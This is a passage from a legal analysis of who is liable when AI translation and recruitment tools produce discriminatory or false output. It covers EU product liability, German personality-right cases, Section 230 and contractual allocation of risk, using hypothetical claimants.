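The decision isn't binding, but there have been similar ones. In 2023 the institute told the dating app Breeze to prevent its matching algorithm from disadvantaging dark-skinned users, a decision that de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius analyse in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2025). In October 2025 France's rights watchdog also found indirect sex discrimination in Facebook's job advertisements, a finding Meta rejected (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

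These decisions would support a claim against a platform that runs its own translator, as Instagram does, especially if the platform never tested how the translator treats different groups. They are less useful against the developer in the Hamburg example, because Meta built its algorithm and used it on its own members, whereas the developer sold a model to another business.

### Google's search suggestions

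A person who can't use discrimination law against a platform may still have a claim under the personality right. In 2010 a German businessman found that Google's search box suggested adding "Scientology" or "fraud" when someone typed his name. He said he had no connection with Scientology and had not been accused of fraud. Google replied that its software only displayed what other users had searched for.

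In May 2013 Germany's Bundesgerichtshof ruled against Google in a case about autocomplete suggestions that appeared when users searched for a man's name (VI ZR 269/12). The court held that users would take the suggestions as a sign of a real connection, and that false ones violated his personality right. It treated the suggestions as Google's own content because Google's software had combined the words. But Google did not have to check every suggestion in advance. It became responsible only once it knew of a violation, usually through a complaint from the person concerned. The case went back to a court in Cologne, which in 2014 ordered Google to stop suggesting "Scientology", a suggestion Google had at first refused to remove when the man complained. He received no money.

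The reasoning also fits the Palestinian designer in Berlin. Meta's software added "terrorists" when it translated her Instagram bio, just as Google's software added "fraud" to a name. After a complaint, Meta would have to remove the insult and prevent it from returning. Meta fixed the error quickly, so she would probably have no claim under this test. The electrician is worse off because she can't complain about a translation she has never seen.

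A warning might not always protect a company. In 2024 a regional court in Kiel held the operator of a business information website liable for a false report that a company was about to lose its registration because it had no assets. Software had compiled the report from public registers. The court reasoned that the operator had chosen to produce its reports automatically and was therefore responsible for the result. A recruitment program that inserts an accusation into an applicant's letter arguably resembles this website more than a search box, since readers take a translation as a statement, not a suggestion.

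### The gap in EU product law

Product liability normally lets an injured person sue a manufacturer she has never dealt with. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The maker of a defective component can be liable as well as the maker of the finished product, so the directive could cover both the language model and the recruitment program. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault.

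However, the directive compensates only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Under Recital 24, discrimination, privacy infringements and pure economic loss should not "by themselves" trigger liability. The electrician's lost job therefore isn't covered. She might have a claim if a doctor diagnosed her with depression caused by the experience, but she would have to show that the defect caused it.

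The hospital patient whose Tigrinya instructions left out the word "not" is in a much better position. If he drinks alcohol with his medicine and falls ill, he has suffered a physical injury. The developer would probably cite *KRONE* (2021), in which the Court of Justice held that printing bad health advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product. The patient could answer that the defect is in software that failed at its task, not in advice somebody wrote. He doesn't need to show that the tool works worse in Tigrinya than in Spanish, because the directive protects him from the consequences of a bad translation, not from discrimination as such.

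In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over AI in other cases, and gave discrimination in AI recruitment as an example of where it would help. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could under some conditions have presumed that the breach caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year.

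The proposal would not have made developers liable for discrimination, so the electrician would still have needed a claim under national law, such as one for negligence. But it would have helped her with evidence, and she lost that help when it was withdrawn. This matters a great deal when the developer holds all the records. The AI Act regulates developers but doesn't give injured people a right to compensation either.

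### Whether Section 230 protects a platform's translator

In the United States, a platform may also have a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prohibits treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is why people generally can't sue Instagram over a user's insult. But a company loses this protection for content it helped create, even "in part".

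In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court in California held that a website isn't immune if it materially contributes to what makes the content illegal. For example, the court said, a website that corrects a user's spelling stays immune, but one that deletes "not" from "he did not steal the artwork" loses its immunity. A machine translator can make the same change, and Instagram's went further by adding an accusation.

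Meta could point out that the editor in this example changed the meaning on purpose. It could also rely on *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), in which another appeals court protected Google. An automated extract in Google's search results had placed a man's name directly after words about indecency with a child, which came from a different case. But Google had only cut and displayed existing text, while Meta's software added the word "terrorists", which no user had written. Section 230 probably doesn't protect a platform whose software adds an insult.

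Section 230 immunity should cover an accurate translation of a user's own insult. A translation that wrongly uses "he" is harder to classify, because the user wrote most of the sentence and the software supplied only the pronoun. In *Liapes*, a case about insurance advertisements, a California court refused Facebook immunity because the company had designed the tools that sorted users by age and sex. A claimant who defeats the immunity defence must still prove the rest of her case.

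### The case for joint liability

Hacker and colleagues argue that developers and deployers should be jointly and severally liable for discriminatory output from generative AI. Under that rule, if a court awarded the electrician €9,000, she could demand the whole amount from either the shipyard or the developer, and the two companies would have to divide the cost between themselves. She wouldn't need to find out whether the fault lay in the training data, the recruitment program or the way the shipyard used the program.

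This would also place some of the cost on the company best able to prevent the error. If 500 employers each paid one applicant €9,000 because of the same fault, the total would be €4.5 million. No single employer would have much reason to sue the developer over €9,000, although the developer might be able to correct the model once for everybody.

The main objection to holding developers liable is that they can't foresee whether someone will use a general tool to translate a menu, a job application or a police file, and they can't check the results. *Geschäftsführer* is a normal translation of "managing director" in many texts but can be unlawful in a job advertisement. It seems unfair to make the developer pay because a customer published the word in the wrong place. Unlimited liability might also lead developers to withdraw languages in which their models are less reliable, which would hurt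 the speakers the rule was meant to help.

The objection is much weaker for the Hamburg error. Adding "terrorists" to a sentence about someone's family is wrong in any ordinary use of a translator, and a developer can test for this without knowing who its customers are. It would therefore be reasonable to hold developers liable for translations that are wrong in any setting and that ordinary testing would reveal, and to hold deployers liable for errors that depend on the setting.

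The GDPR already has a limited form of joint liability. If several companies are responsible for damage from the same unlawful use of personal data, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. A company that only processes data for another is liable only if it broke its own duties or ignored the other company's instructions. The electrician could use this rule because the false sentence is personal data about her, but she would have to show that the software company had done one of these things.

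### What disclaimers and contracts can shift

Many translation tools warn that their output may contain errors. The electrician never accepted such a warning, so it can't take away her rights against the shipyard. Even if the shipyard put one on its application form, German law would not let the warning limit her rights under the AGG. The Product Liability Directive also forbids companies from using a contract to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person.

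A warning can still affect the facts of a case. If Instagram labels a sentence as an automatic translation, fewer readers will think that the designer called herself a terrorist, which reduces the damage to her reputation. But the label also shows that the company knew about the risk of errors.

Contracts matter more between the companies. Suppose the shipyard pays the electrician €9,000 and asks the software company to reimburse it. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees, say €3,000, the shipyard would still have to pay the other €6,000. If the contract also requires a person to check any translation that affects a hiring decision, the shipyard may recover nothing, because it ignored that condition. But even between businesses, German courts can refuse to enforce standard terms that exclude liability for gross negligence or deprive the contract of its purpose,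 so a very low limit might be unenforceable.

Chang thinks contracts are a good answer to the worry that liability would ruin software companies. Workday already negotiates with its customers over who will bear the costs of liability, and he expects vendors and employers to divide them sensibly. This is plausible for a large employer with its own lawyers, but a small clinic usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms, which may even require the clinic to pay the supplier's legal costs.

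American law also limits what such contracts can do. The Supreme Court held in *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981) that Title VII gives an employer no right to make another responsible party share the cost, so an employer normally needs a contract for this. But a court might refuse to enforce the contract. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a company that had built apartments without proper access for disabled people wanted its architect to cover the whole cost. A federal appeals court refused because a company that could pass on all its liability would have less reason to obey the law. An American employer that buys a translation tool with a promise of full reimbursement could face the same objection.
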